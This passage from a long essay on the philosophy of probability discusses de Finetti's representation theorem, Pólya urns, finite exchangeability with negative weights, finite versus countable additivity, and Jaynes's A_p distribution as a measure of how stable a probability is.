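With seven red balls out of ten, this probability is 0.175. With 70 out of 100 it is 0.149, and with 700 out of 1,000 it is 0.1472. Drawing with replacement would give 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Removing two or three balls from a large urn hardly changes its composition, so drawing without replacement becomes almost the same as drawing with replacement, and K/N plays the role of p.

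Finally, let N increase without limit. Because Ann's opinions about 1,000 tosses must agree with her opinions about the first 100, her weights on the possible values of K/N converge to a single distribution, F. Only one F can fit her opinions. When k equals n, the formula gives her degree of belief in n heads in a row as the average of p^n, and the averages of p, p², p³ and so on determine a distribution between 0 and 1. Someone who knew what Ann would pay for a ticket on n heads in a row, for every n, could therefore work out her prior.

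### An urn with no p in it

The Pólya urn, named after the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, shows how a parameter can appear in the mathematics although nobody put one in. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats the procedure. Writing H for red and T for black, the probabilities for two reds and a black are:

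| Order | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| THH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

Reordering the draws can change the individual factors but not their product. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and so on, while the numerators count up separately for each colour, so a sequence with k reds in n draws has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)! whatever its order. This equals the integral of p^k(1−p)^(n−k) under the uniform prior. After k reds in n draws, the urn holds k+1 red balls out of n+2, so the rule of succession's probability for another red, (k+1)/(n+2), is the proportion of red balls in the urn.

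The mixing distribution can also be derived from the totals, as in the proof. Each order with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders, so each total from 0 to n has probability 1/(n+1). Bayes assumed this for an event about which we know nothing. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, works through this case and plots the proportion of successes for 5, 20 and 100 trials. The bars within each plot are equally tall, and they become more closely packed as the number of trials grows, approaching the uniform distribution.

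An urn that starts with a red balls and b black ones gives a Beta(a, b) prior in the same way. If it starts with ten of each and seven of the first ten draws are red, it then holds 17 red balls out of 30. This is why the Beta(10, 10) prior gave 17/30 for the coin. Poirier reports a converse, that only Beta priors make the predictive probability a fixed starting value plus a fixed amount for each success. Ann could therefore choose a Beta prior by deciding how strongly each result should affect her predictions, without thinking about p.

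The Pólya urn counts against the assumption that a successful coin model must have found a constant chance. The proportion of red balls changes with every draw. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, even if red balls eventually make up 70% of the urn. An observer who saw only the results could not distinguish this urn from a coin whose fixed chance somebody had picked uniformly at random.

The two setups still differ physically. Suppose that after a long run of draws, 70% of them red, someone empties the urn and starts again with one ball of each colour. An observer who knows how the urn works should return to a probability of 1/2 for red on the next draw. Picking up the coin and starting a new series would not justify the same change. De Finetti could describe the difference as a further opinion about what happens after a reset, but that opinion does not follow from the exchangeability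 of the original sequence.

### What the prior is about

De Finetti's theorem lets Ann explain her prior without referring to a hidden chance. As a bet, her 10% probability that p lies between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes a probability of 101/1,001, or about 0.101, that 1,000 tosses will include between 450 and 550 heads. For a million tosses and the same range of proportions, the probability is even closer to 0.1. She can be quite sure that her confidence in the next head is 1/2 and still be very unsure about the proportion of heads in a long series.

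Other statements about p have similar translations. After seven heads in ten tosses, "my estimate of p is 0.667" means that Ann expects about 667 heads in the next 1,000 tosses. "The probability that p exceeds one half is 0.89" means, very nearly, that she is 89% confident that more than half of those tosses will land heads. The phrase "given that p is 0.7", which seemed to refer to nothing Ann could learn, becomes "given that 700 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads". On that condition, her degree of belief that the first three tosses land HHT is the 0.1472 found above, almost equal to 0.7² × 0.3.

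Mathematically, p can be treated as the limiting proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses, and the prior F as Ann's opinion about that limit, because an exchangeable opinion implies certainty that the proportion will converge. Poirier points out that this commits Ann to believing almost surely that the limit exists in her "personal world", but not to its existing in the physical universe. Even if it does exist, calling it a probability invites confusion. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, thought that a limiting frequency is better called a frequency.

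But nobody will ever see the end of an endless series, so a bet on its limiting frequency is no easier to settle than a bet on a chance. On the reading that best fits de Finetti's standards, Ann's real opinions are about the number of heads in 100 tosses, or 1,000, or a million, and F is a convenient summary that fits all of them approximately. The preface to de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*, reproduced in part in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, similarly presents "objective" definitions of probability as auxiliary devices. The philosopher C. D. Broad's finite version of the rule of succession doesn't need the summary at all. Zabell notes that it replaces p with the fraction of successes in a fixed number of trials, which removes the objection to probabilities of probabilities.

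De Finetti returned to that objection in a 1977 paper, "Probabilities of Probabilities: A Real Problem or a Misunderstanding?" He thought that talk of an unknown probability was meaningless, but saw nothing wrong with being uncertain about a fact that would affect one's probability for something else, such as the contents of an urn. He had already contrasted the urn with a biased coin on this ground in "Foresight", where he called the proportion of each colour in an urn "an objective fact which can be directly verified".

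Hintikka points out this contrast and questions whether the urn has to be finite. The theorem makes the coin more like the urn, because people can also verify the number of heads in the next 1,000 tosses. But the balls are in the urn now, whether or not anyone draws them, while the 1,000 tosses may never happen. If someone melts the coin after three tosses, there is no long series for Ann's prior to be about. A propensity theorist can still say that the coin and the tossing method had a chance of heads. De Finetti can say only that Ann had opinions about tosses that never happened, and that any bets on them are called off.

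His account does better with general laws. The philosopher Ian Hacking denied that betting on a law makes sense and cited de Finetti in support. Hintikka thinks the theorem shows the reverse, because a subjectivist can use it to say what such a bet would amount to. Haldane's prior, for example, gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that every trial succeeds. Under this prior, the probability of n successes in a row is 1/2 + 1/(2(n+1)), which is 0.545 for ten trials and 0.5005 for a thousand, and never falls below one half. Under the uniform prior, it is 1/(n+1), which shrinks towards zero. The two priors imply very different prices for bets on long runs of successes, and anyone can settle a bet on a particular run of a thousand trials.

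### Does exchangeability presuppose chance?

The British statistician I. J. Good thought that this explanation was backwards. He held that nobody would judge trials exchangeable without already having in mind physical probability and at least approximate independence. Asked why HHT and THH are equally probable, most people would say that it is the same coin each time, that the tosser does nothing different, and that the coin has no memory. This sounds very much as if they believe that the chance of heads is constant and that earlier tosses do not affect it. If so, they reason from chances to exchangeable opinions, as followers of the Principal Principle do, and the theorem only recovers what they had already assumed.

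One reply is that people can judge events exchangeable because they know nothing that distinguishes them. Poirier cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who describes such a judgement as a confession that the observer cannot tell the quantities apart. When Ann has relevant information, she may well stop judging the events exchangeable. Serafino gives the example of a footballer practising penalties, for whom three misses followed by two goals is more probable than two goals followed by three misses, because practice improves accuracy. Someone who has never heard of chance could understand both the judgement that events are exchangeable and the judgement that they are not.

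People can also hold exchangeable opinions about things that have no chances. Elsewhere in the preface to *Theory of Probability*, which appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti allows for uncertainty about the forgotten past, and even about things we could work out but for which we "are not willing or able to make the effort". Suppose Ann considers whether the digits of π after the thousandth decimal place are even or odd. If she has not looked them up, she might reasonably give even, even, odd the same probability as odd, even, even. She knows that arithmetic fixes every digit, so she cannot be relying on a physical chance. Good's objection is therefore false as a claim about every exchangeable judgement.

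It is harder to answer as a claim about how firmly people hold such judgements. If Ann's opinion about an endless series is exchangeable, she is committed to never learning anything from the order of the results. If the first 100 tosses alternated between heads and tails, her uniform prior would still give heads a probability of 51/102, or one half, on the next toss. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz doubts that a rational person would start with opinions like this, because the series might follow a pattern. He suggests that, apart from a limited number of patterned sequences, the person's opinion may be a mixture of the kind de Finetti described.

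Someone who believes that the coin has a constant chance of heads, unaffected by earlier tosses, has a reason to rule out patterns in advance, while someone who is merely ignorant of the order does not. This difference gives Good's objection much of its force. De Finetti can answer that knowledge of the coin and the tossing method also provides a reason, without mentioning chance. A coin that has just landed is in nearly the same condition as before, and the tosser neither remembers nor controls the result. But these are claims about the physical world, and a propensity theorist will say that they describe what makes the chance constant.

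How someone came to hold an opinion is also separate from what it commits them to. Ann's opinions about coin tosses may have become exchangeable because a teacher told her that coins have chances. If she stops believing the teacher but keeps her opinions about sequences of tosses, the theorem still applies and her predictions stay the same. So Good may well have been right about how most people come to hold exchangeable opinions, but de Finetti was right that they could stop believing in chances and calculate as before.

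Hintikka wrote that there were few satisfactory philosophical discussions of the theorem's significance, and that the best was R. B. Braithwaite's "On Unknown Probabilities" (1957). He thought exchangeability offered an interesting insight into learning from experience, but found it unclear which probability assignments represent rational learning. "Foresight" claims that a rich enough experience always leads us to expect future frequencies close to the observed ones, but exchangeability alone does not guarantee this. Someone who is certain that p is 0.5 has exchangeable opinions, yet would still give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads after seeing a million heads. De Finetti's rules allow this opinion, and because he does not believe in a true chance, he cannot call the opinion mistaken for differing from it.

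### Predicting without the parameter

If p is only a device, it should be possible to do without it. Fortini and Petrone review an approach to statistics that starts from a predictive rule, which gives the probability of the next outcome after any results so far. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of every sequence, as it did for the Pólya urn. The representation theorem can then supply the parameter and the prior if they are wanted. Fortini and Petrone call this a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior", and they find it particularly attractive in complex models whose parameters are hard to interpret.

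To produce exchangeable opinions about heads and tails, a prediction rule must meet two conditions, which not every sensible-looking rule does. Its predictions may depend on the numbers of heads and tails so far, but not on their order, and at every stage it must give "heads then tails" the same probability as "tails then heads". The rule of succession meets both conditions. After k heads in n tosses, it gives each sequence the probability (k+1)(n−k+1)/[(n+2)(n+3)].

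Suppose instead that Ann begins with a probability of 0.5 for heads, raises it to 0.6 after a head, and leaves it at 0.5 after a tail. She then gives HT a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and TH a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her opinions are coherent, but no prior over a fixed p reproduces them. Fortini and Petrone acknowledge that the conditions can be difficult to satisfy in practice, and also study prediction algorithms that become exchangeable only in the long run.

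Fortini and Petrone accept that parameters may have a natural interpretation even when nobody can observe them, and that inference about them remains a central problem. But they warn against reading the mathematics as a description of how the data arose. Suppose someone draws with replacement from an urn whose contents she does not know. The theorem represents her opinion as if someone had first picked the contents at random from her prior and then started drawing. In fact, the contents were already fixed, and nobody picked them from her prior.

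Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, use the theorem to defend a view close to de Finetti's, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. They ask what role the idea of chance plays in our reasoning, and whether something else could fill it. They suggest that a doctor who says a treatment has a 60% chance of success began with exchangeable opinions about her patients and has now seen enough cases for her mixing distribution to be concentrated near 0.6. Her statement seems to describe a hidden property of the treatment, but her prediction for the next patient is the same with or without that property, so they regard it as unnecessary.

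One reader of their essay objected that this view makes ordinary self-criticism contradictory. People say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high; I was ignoring the evidence." If the probability were just the speaker's degree of belief, she would be saying that her degree of belief was low but actually high. De Finetti could take her to mean that she now rejects the way she judged the evidence at the time. This removes the contradiction, but it means she is only judging her old opinion by her new one, whereas she probably thought she had been wrong about a fact.

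Other readers pointed to quantum mechanics, where some theories treat chance as fundamental. Herrmann agreed that the theorem does not rule chances out, and that anyone who gives such a theory some probability should leave room for chance in the world. He and his co-authors lean towards thinking there are no chances, but their argument shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning does not need them. One of the readers added that evidence for degrees of belief is not evidence against chances, because both may well exist.

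## Short sequences, urns and the appeal to infinity

De Finetti's theorem applies only if Ann's opinions would stay exchangeable however long the sequence became. But many ordinary sequences end. A dealer runs out of cards after 52, and an urn empties if nobody puts the balls back. Ann can ignore order completely when judging such a sequence and still have opinions that don't match any prior over p.

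### Two balls in an urn

An urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone draws both. Red then white has probability 1/2, and so does white then red. Two reds or two whites are impossible. Swapping the two draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable.

No prior over p can give both two reds and two whites a probability of zero. The probability of two reds is the average of p², which is zero only if p is certain to be 0. The probability of two whites is the average of (1−p)², which is zero only if p is certain to be 1.

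Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, trace the failure to negative correlation. Under any prior over p, drawing a red ball first never lowers the probability of drawing a second, because the average of p² is at least the square of the average of p. Drawing without replacement does lower it, because each red ball taken out leaves fewer behind.

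Nobody can add a third exchangeable draw to this example, because any two of the three draws would have to differ in colour, which is impossible with only two colours. A longer sequence therefore restricts what Ann can believe about a pair of results. With only two draws, she can be certain that they differ. With three such draws, the probability that any given pair differs is at most 2/3, and with ten it is at most 5/9. If the sequence could go on for ever, the maximum is 1/2, which is also the largest possible value of 2p(1−p), the probability that two independent trials differ. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023), in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability*, calculate similar limits for rolls of a die.

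### How long is long enough?

The first step of de Finetti's proof turns Ann's opinions into a mixture of draws without replacement from urns. For a sequence of fixed length, this step is already an exact theorem. The weights in the mixture are her degrees of belief about the total number of successes, so they are ordinary probabilities and are unique. In the two-ball example, all the weight is on the urn with one red ball.

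The parameter p becomes useful when we look at a small part of a long sequence. Suppose Ann's opinions are exchangeable for n tosses of a coin, but we ask only about the first k. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, prove that some prior over p gives every event in those k tosses a probability within 2k/n of Ann's. (They measure the difference on a scale from 0 to 2, so their figure is 4k/n.) For the first ten tosses out of a thousand, the difference is at most 0.02.

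They also prove a limit of k(k−1)/(2n) on the error, which holds for any number of kinds of outcome. For a coin, it is the smaller of the two limits when k is less than 5. For both draws from the two-ball urn, k and n are both 2, so this limit is 1/2. The error is that large because the two draws are certain to differ in colour, while under any prior over p they differ with probability at most 1/2.

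To see how the error shrinks, suppose Ann is certain that exactly half the tosses in a series will land heads. No prior over p can give five heads in the first ten tosses a probability above 0.246, the value when p is 1/2.

| Tosses in the series | Ann's probability of five heads in the first ten | Largest error possible for any event, 2k/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.344 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.259 | 0.2 |
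| 1,000 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

With 20 tosses the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With 1,000 tosses, treating the series as infinite introduces almost no error. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review results of this kind and add two bounds for relative entropy, another measure of the difference between distributions. Neither new bound depends on the number of possible outcomes.

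Benavoli and colleagues point out that every real experiment is finite, but that practitioners still use the infinite theorem because it gives a simple picture of how the data arise. This is reasonable for a long series, but a short one requires either the urns or another way to justify p.

### Negative weights

Jaynes showed in 1986 that if some of the weights on p can be negative, the formula with p is exact for any exchangeable sequence of two-valued trials, however short. Kerns and Székely extended the result to outcomes of every kind. According to Benavoli and colleagues, de Finetti already knew of it. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan, in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*, give a shorter proof and note that the result follows from linear algebra when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

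The two-ball urn shows where the negative numbers come from. If the drawer puts the first ball back, p is 1/2, and the probabilities are 1/4 for two reds, 1/4 for two whites and 1/2 for different colours. To get from there to certainty of different colours, we double everything and then subtract the unwanted reds and whites. This puts a weight of 2 on p = 1/2 and a weight of −1/2 on each of p = 0 and p = 1. The weights add up to 1, and they give the right answers:

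two reds: −1/2 × 0 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0

two whites: −1/2 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 0 = 0

red then white: −1/2 × 0 + 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

Bayes's theorem still works. After a first red, we multiply each weight by p and rescale so that the total is 1. The weights on 0, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 2 and −1. The probability of a second red is then 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is correct because only the white ball is left.

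The weights are much harder to interpret. If p is a chance, the weight on p = 1 should be Ann's degree of belief that red is certain to come up, but that weight is −1/2, and a degree of belief cannot be negative. As a betting price, it would mean that Ann would pay someone 50p to take away a ticket that might win her £1 and could never cost her anything. The weight of 2 would mean paying £2 for a ticket that wins at most £1. Propensity theorists have no reason to accept any of this, since they can say that the chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw and then either 0 or 1 on the second, so the urn has no constant chance for Ann to be uncertain about.

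Jaynes's reading has the same difficulty, because plausibilities also run from 0 to 1. Someone who knows what the two-ball urn holds has only one hypothesis about its contents, with a plausibility of 1. The two draws are still not independent given that hypothesis, because seeing the first ball reveals the colour of the second.

De Finetti's reading allows negative weights if the mixing distribution is only a device for calculating Ann's opinions about the draws, as long as those opinions are coherent. Coherence has to be checked each time, since weights of −1, 3 and −1 on the same three values would give two reds a probability of −1/4. But the weights no longer express an opinion about anything, not even about a long-run frequency, and they are not unique. Weights of −2, 5 and −2 on p = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 give the same probabilities for the two draws.

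Kerns and Székely concede that they may seem to have "traded one conceptual difficulty for another" and defend the method as a mathematical technique. They also apply it to electrons, no two of which can occupy the same state. If only two states are available, two electrons must occupy one each, which gives the same probabilities as the two-ball urn. Negative weights let us build these probabilities from models in which the particles are independent, but Kerns and Székely say they are not offering a physical explanation of the weights.

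### A coin tossed three times

With a real urn, nobody needs negative weights, because Ann is uncertain about what the urn contains, which is an ordinary fact. This holds whether or not the balls are put back after being drawn, and even if nobody ever draws any. Propensity theorists, de Finetti and Jaynes can all agree on this.

Unlike an urn, a coin that someone tosses three times and then melts has no contents to be unsure about. The exact theorem uses the number of heads in the three tosses instead. Under the uniform prior, each number from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4, so the probability of a third head after two heads is 3/4, which agrees with the rule of succession. De Finetti can make every prediction about the coin this way without mentioning p.

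But when the three tosses are over, he has nothing left to be uncertain about. A propensity theorist who started from the uniform prior and saw three heads still doesn't know the chance of heads. The posterior mean is 0.8, and the probability that the chance is below 0.8 is 0.41.

In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) argue against relying on exchangeability alone, because if only a few trials are possible, it makes no sense to judge an infinite sequence exchangeable, even as an approximation. A follower of de Finetti can use finite exchangeability instead, but then cannot interpret the formulas with p, which a propensity theorist may still use. The paper's "circumstances", which are hypotheses about the setup, do not depend on the number of trials either. If Ann knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, she can wonder which it is even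 if nobody will ever toss it.

De Finetti could reply that Ann is free to imagine the tosses continuing and to have opinions about them. She is, but her opinions about the three real tosses do not determine her opinions about the imaginary ones. Suppose Ann has the uniform prior, while Ben thinks that p is either 0.211 or 0.789 (exactly 1/2 ± 1/(2√3)), with equal probability. The averages of p, p² and p³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for both, so they agree on the probability of every possible result of three tosses. They would first disagree about a fourth toss, since Ann gives four heads in a row a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.194.

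If the coin will be melted after three tosses, no bet on those tosses can reveal a difference between Ann and Ben. For a propensity theorist, they still disagree about the coin, because Ann gives a 10% probability to its chance being between 0.45 and 0.55, while Ben rules out a chance in that range. On de Finetti's reading, they disagree only about tosses that will never happen.

De Finetti's answer may seem right to someone who thinks that an opinion must make a difference to some possible bet. It is less convincing if Ben has a reason for his prior, such as knowing that the coin came from a factory that makes only two shapes of bent coin. The shape is then as much a fact as the contents of an urn, and anyone could settle a bet on it by examining the coin before it goes into the furnace. De Finetti could accept that bet too, but Ben's prior would then be an opinion about the coin's shape,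 as Jaynes would read it, and Ben would not need to imagine further tosses.

### Finite and countable additivity

In the preface to *Probability Theory* (1995), the book he left unfinished when he died in 1998, Jaynes recalls believing for some time that he and de Finetti agreed closely. He was surprised to find that "little more than a loose philosophical agreement" remained. He objected mainly to how de Finetti treated infinite sets.

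The standard example is a lottery that picks one positive whole number, with every number equally probable. Each number must have probability 0, because any larger probability, added up over enough numbers, would exceed 1. Both men accepted finite additivity, the rule that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite list of events. In this lottery it would make the probability that some number wins 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although one number has to win.

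De Finetti accepted the lottery and rejected countable additivity as a general requirement. With countable additivity, the tickets must have unequal probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which would give the first ten tickets 99.9% of the probability. He thought it strange that a formal axiom should force anyone to put nearly all their confidence in a finite set of tickets, perhaps chosen arbitrarily.

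Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, notes an argument against de Finetti that uses his own method of betting. If Ann gives every number probability 0, she should be willing to give away a ticket paying £1 on each of them. Someone who takes all the tickets is then certain to win £1 from her. De Finetti's coherence requirement does not rule this out, because it covers only finite collections of bets.

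Jaynes thought the infinite lottery itself was the mistake. He had derived the rules of probability only for finite sets of propositions, and he allowed an infinite set only as the well-behaved limit of finite ones. His "finite sets policy" is to do the arithmetic with a finite number of terms first, then see how the answer changes as that number grows. A lottery with N tickets gives each one a probability of 1/N, and these add up to 1 however large N is. As N grows, the probability that the winner is among the first thousand tickets shrinks towards 0, but a list of zeros never has to add up to 1.

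Jaynes (1994), in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, a draft chapter of the same book, considers two lotteries that each draw one number from 100 tickets, with every pair of numbers equally probable. The probability that the second number is larger than the first is 0.495. If Ann learns that the first number is 3, this rises to 0.97, and if she learns that it is 97, it falls to 0.03. The average over every first number she might learn is 0.495, as it should be.

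Now suppose that both lotteries are endless. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so on seeing it Ann would become certain that the second is larger. By the same reasoning, if she saw only the second number, she would become certain that the first is larger. She can predict both results before seeing either number. Her present probability that the second is larger cannot equal the average of her later probabilities in both cases, because that average is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. De Finetti called this kind of failure "nonconglomerability", and his rules permit it.

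Jaynes attributes the failure to going to infinity before counting. If the first lottery has twice as many tickets as the second, the probability that the second number is larger approaches 1/4 as both lotteries grow. If the first has half as many, the probability approaches 3/4. "Two endless lotteries" does not specify which limit to take, so Jaynes denies that the question has an answer until someone specifies the limit.

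This is a good reply to the example, but Jaynes drew a broader conclusion from such cases and attacked much of modern mathematics for its treatment of infinite sets. In a critical blog post about the book, Benfield objects that mathematicians cleared up the misunderstandings behind these complaints more than a century ago. He agrees that urn problems do not require measure theory, the standard theory behind countably additive probability, but says mathematicians developed it for harder problems involving infinity and limits. Jaynes held that his policy gives the same results as measure theory where a well-behaved limit exists.

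For coins, the dispute doesn't change the probability of any finite sequence. The proof of de Finetti's theorem is consistent with Jaynes's policy, since it counts arrangements of N tosses before letting N grow. The uniform prior over p can arise in the same way, from urns of increasing size in which every number of red balls is equally probable. If k of the first n balls drawn without replacement are red, the probability that the next is red is (k+1)/(n+2) whatever the size of the urn, as long as a ball remains, so taking the limit doesn't change it.

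The dispute does matter to anyone who interprets p as the limiting proportion of heads in an endless series. Ann's certainty that the proportion will converge depends on countable additivity. With finite additivity alone, she could accept the formula for every finite number of tosses and still doubt that a limit exists. Exchangeability still commits her to a weaker prediction that people can check. Whatever her prior, she must be more than 99% confident that the proportion of heads after 10,000 tosses will be within one percentage point of the proportion after 20,000.

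## Jaynes's A_p distribution and the stability of a probability

De Finetti's theorem is about infinite sequences of similar events, and its finite versions are about sequences of a fixed length. Many propositions belong to neither kind of sequence, but Jaynes thought that an opinion about one of them could still contain more than a single probability. In chapter 18 of *Probability Theory*, he gives each of two propositions a probability of about 1/2. One is that a penny he has examined and found round and evenly weighted will land heads. The other is that there was once life on Mars. If the penny then landed tails five times in a row, he would still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, but one more fact about Mars could completely change his opinion about life there.

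Popper had used a similar contrast against subjective theories of probability. Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she then watches a million tosses and half of them land heads, she has learned a great deal about the penny but still gives heads a probability of 1/2. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

Jaynes once argued that each proposition might need two numbers, one for its plausibility and one for how well that plausibility would withstand new evidence. He later decided that the ordinary rules of probability could express both if they were applied to a new kind of proposition.

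### The definition of A_p

For any proposition A, such as "there was once life on Mars", Jaynes defines a further proposition A_p by the equation

P(A | A_p E) = p,

where E is any additional evidence. Put into words, A_p says that the probability of A is p "regardless of anything else you may have been told". There is one such proposition for every p from 0 to 1, and no two of them can be true together. Jaynes's book is about an imaginary robot that reasons by the rules of probability, and the robot can spread a density over these propositions. If g(p) is the density given everything the robot knows so far, then

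P(A) = ∫ P(A | A_p) g(p) dp = ∫ p g(p) dp.

The probability of A is therefore the mean of the density. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, finds this rule in Jaynes's 1958 lectures. He adds that a clever bettor could exploit anyone whose probability for A differed from the mean. The densities for the penny and for Mars have the same mean, but the penny's is a narrow peak at 1/2 and the one for Mars is spread out.

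Jaynes also wanted the density to serve as a memory. A robot that searches through everything it has ever learned each time it meets a question will become slower as it gets older. People tend to remember their conclusions and forget the details that led to them. When new evidence F arrives, Bayes's theorem gives

new density = constant × g(p) × P(F | A_p),

and the old evidence appears only through g(p). For example, a robot that starts from a uniform density and sees 20 heads and 20 tails ends up with Beta(21, 21). It can then forget the forty results and keep the two numbers.

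This works for a coin because, once p is given, earlier tosses are irrelevant to later ones. But the definition of A_p guarantees only that old evidence is irrelevant to A once A_p is given. The old evidence may still be relevant to the new evidence. Suppose the robot starts from the uniform density, reads in a newspaper that the first toss landed heads, and raises its probability for heads on the next toss to 2/3. A second newspaper then reports the same toss. If the robot has kept only the density, it will count the head twice and move to 3/4. To avoid this, it has to remember where its density came from, so the density cannot always replace the evidence.

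Jaynes claimed only that the density for A_p obeyed the same mathematical rules as a probability, not that it was a "real probability", and he gave it a different notation. He pictured an outer robot that reasons about the world and an inner robot that observes the outer one and reasons about what it is doing. Ordinary probabilities belong to the outer robot and the density for A_p belongs to the inner one.

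### Measuring stability

With repeated tosses, a density's width determines how far the next result will move the probability of heads. After one head, the new mean is the average of p² divided by the average of p. Subtracting the old mean gives

change after one head = variance of the density ÷ its mean.

The four densities below all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss.

| Density | Standard deviation | Probability of heads after one head | After five tails instead |
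|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.011 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Beta(21, 21) | 0.076 | 22/43 = 0.512 | 0.447 |
| Uniform | 0.289 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.143 |
| Beta(1/40, 1/40) | 0.488 | 41/42 = 0.976 | 0.005 |

Someone who still says 1/2 after five tails, as Jaynes does, needs a density more like the first than the second. The last density suits someone who is fairly sure that the coin nearly always lands the same way but has no idea which way. It gives about 89% probability to p being within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

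Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, gives an example that also addresses Popper's paradox. A defective machine makes coins, of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 1/2, and a single head would raise it to 0.99. But if the first two tosses are a head and a tail, the coin must be fair. The mean of the distribution is then 1/2 again, but its width is zero, so further tosses cannot change the probability of heads.

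Evidence can also widen a density. Pearl considers a coin from a dishonest gambler. Its chance of heads is 0.5 with probability 0.8, 0.6 with probability 0.1, and 0.4 with probability 0.1, so the standard deviation of the chance is about 0.045. If the gambler admits to having loaded the coin but does not say which way, the overall probability of heads stays at 1/2 and the standard deviation rises to 0.1.

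The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977) measured stability more directly. *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* takes a list of statements that might be true and measures how far learning them could change a probability. Resiliency is 1 minus the largest possible change, excluding evidence that logically settles the question. If the only statement on the list is the result of the next toss, the probability of heads has a resiliency of 0.988 under Beta(21, 21) and 0.524 under Beta(1/40, 1/40).

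Two densities can have the same width but different resiliency. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.998 to a coin's being fair and divides the rest equally between its being two-headed and two-tailed. Ben's density is Beta(249.5, 249.5). Both densities have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.022, and one head would move both Ann and Ben to 0.501. But ten heads in a row would move Ann to 0.753 and Ben only to 0.510, because Ann gives some probability to a coin that always lands heads, while Ben gives almost none to a coin with anything near that bias. Over the next ten tosses, her resiliency is about 0.75 and his is 0.99. We can use the width to predict how the first result will affect them, but predicting their reaction to a long run requires the whole density.

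The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to look for more evidence. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* notes that new information is usually worth more to a person whose probability is less resilient, since that probability is more likely to change.

### A proposition with no trials

There is only one Mars, with one history, so there are no trials whose order Ann could ignore, and exchangeability does not apply to her opinion about life there. The calculations for coins do not carry over directly either. They assumed that the next toss lands heads with the same probability p, which is why a head multiplies the density by p. A discovery on Mars is not a second instance of life on Mars, so someone has to decide how probable the discovery would be under each A_p, and the definition of A_p does not determine that.

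Ann can supply the missing link with an ordinary hypothesis. Suppose she gives past life on Mars a probability of 0.9 if the planet had lakes for a long time and 0.1 if it did not, and considers the two cases equally probable. Her overall probability is then 1/2. Her density for p has two equal spikes, at 0.1 and 0.9, and a standard deviation of 0.4. Reliable news about the lakes would move her probability to one of those two values.

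De Finetti could describe all this without an A_p, using bets that are called off unless some condition holds. Ann, for example, would pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if there was life on Mars and is called off if the lakes did not last. Pearl takes his account of confidence from de Finetti's 1977 paper, which has an example about a football match that, like the history of Mars, happens only once. A man hesitates to state a probability that his team will win because it depends on whether a star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. In Pearl's version, each favourable answer adds 0.1 to a starting probability of 0.4. The chances of a favourable answer are 0.4 for the player, 0.7 for the field and 0.2 for the bonus. The probability of a win is therefore 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.078 across the possible combinations. If the man learns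 that the star will play and hears a forecast favouring rain by four to one, the probability rises to 0.557 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

Porta Mana and colleagues explain the feeling of being sure or unsure in a similar way. A person feels sure of giving heads a probability of 1/2 when the hypotheses she finds most plausible all lead to roughly 1/2, and unsure when they lead to very different values that average 1/2.

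These accounts concern the hypotheses that are still open, whether or not anyone will be able to test them. Pearl discusses a patient who has a 10% probability of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is in that clinic. The doctor is unsure of the 10% before she asks about symptoms and may be much surer of it afterwards, even if it is still 10%. One could explain the difference by saying that further questions are now unlikely to change the probability. Pearl objects that the same is true when a patient refuses to answer any questions, and nobody would say that the refusal made the 10% more reliable. If no new mission ever goes to Mars, Ann's probability may stay at 1/2 for the rest of her life, but it will remain unstable in Jaynes's sense.

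### Which evidence the definition must exclude

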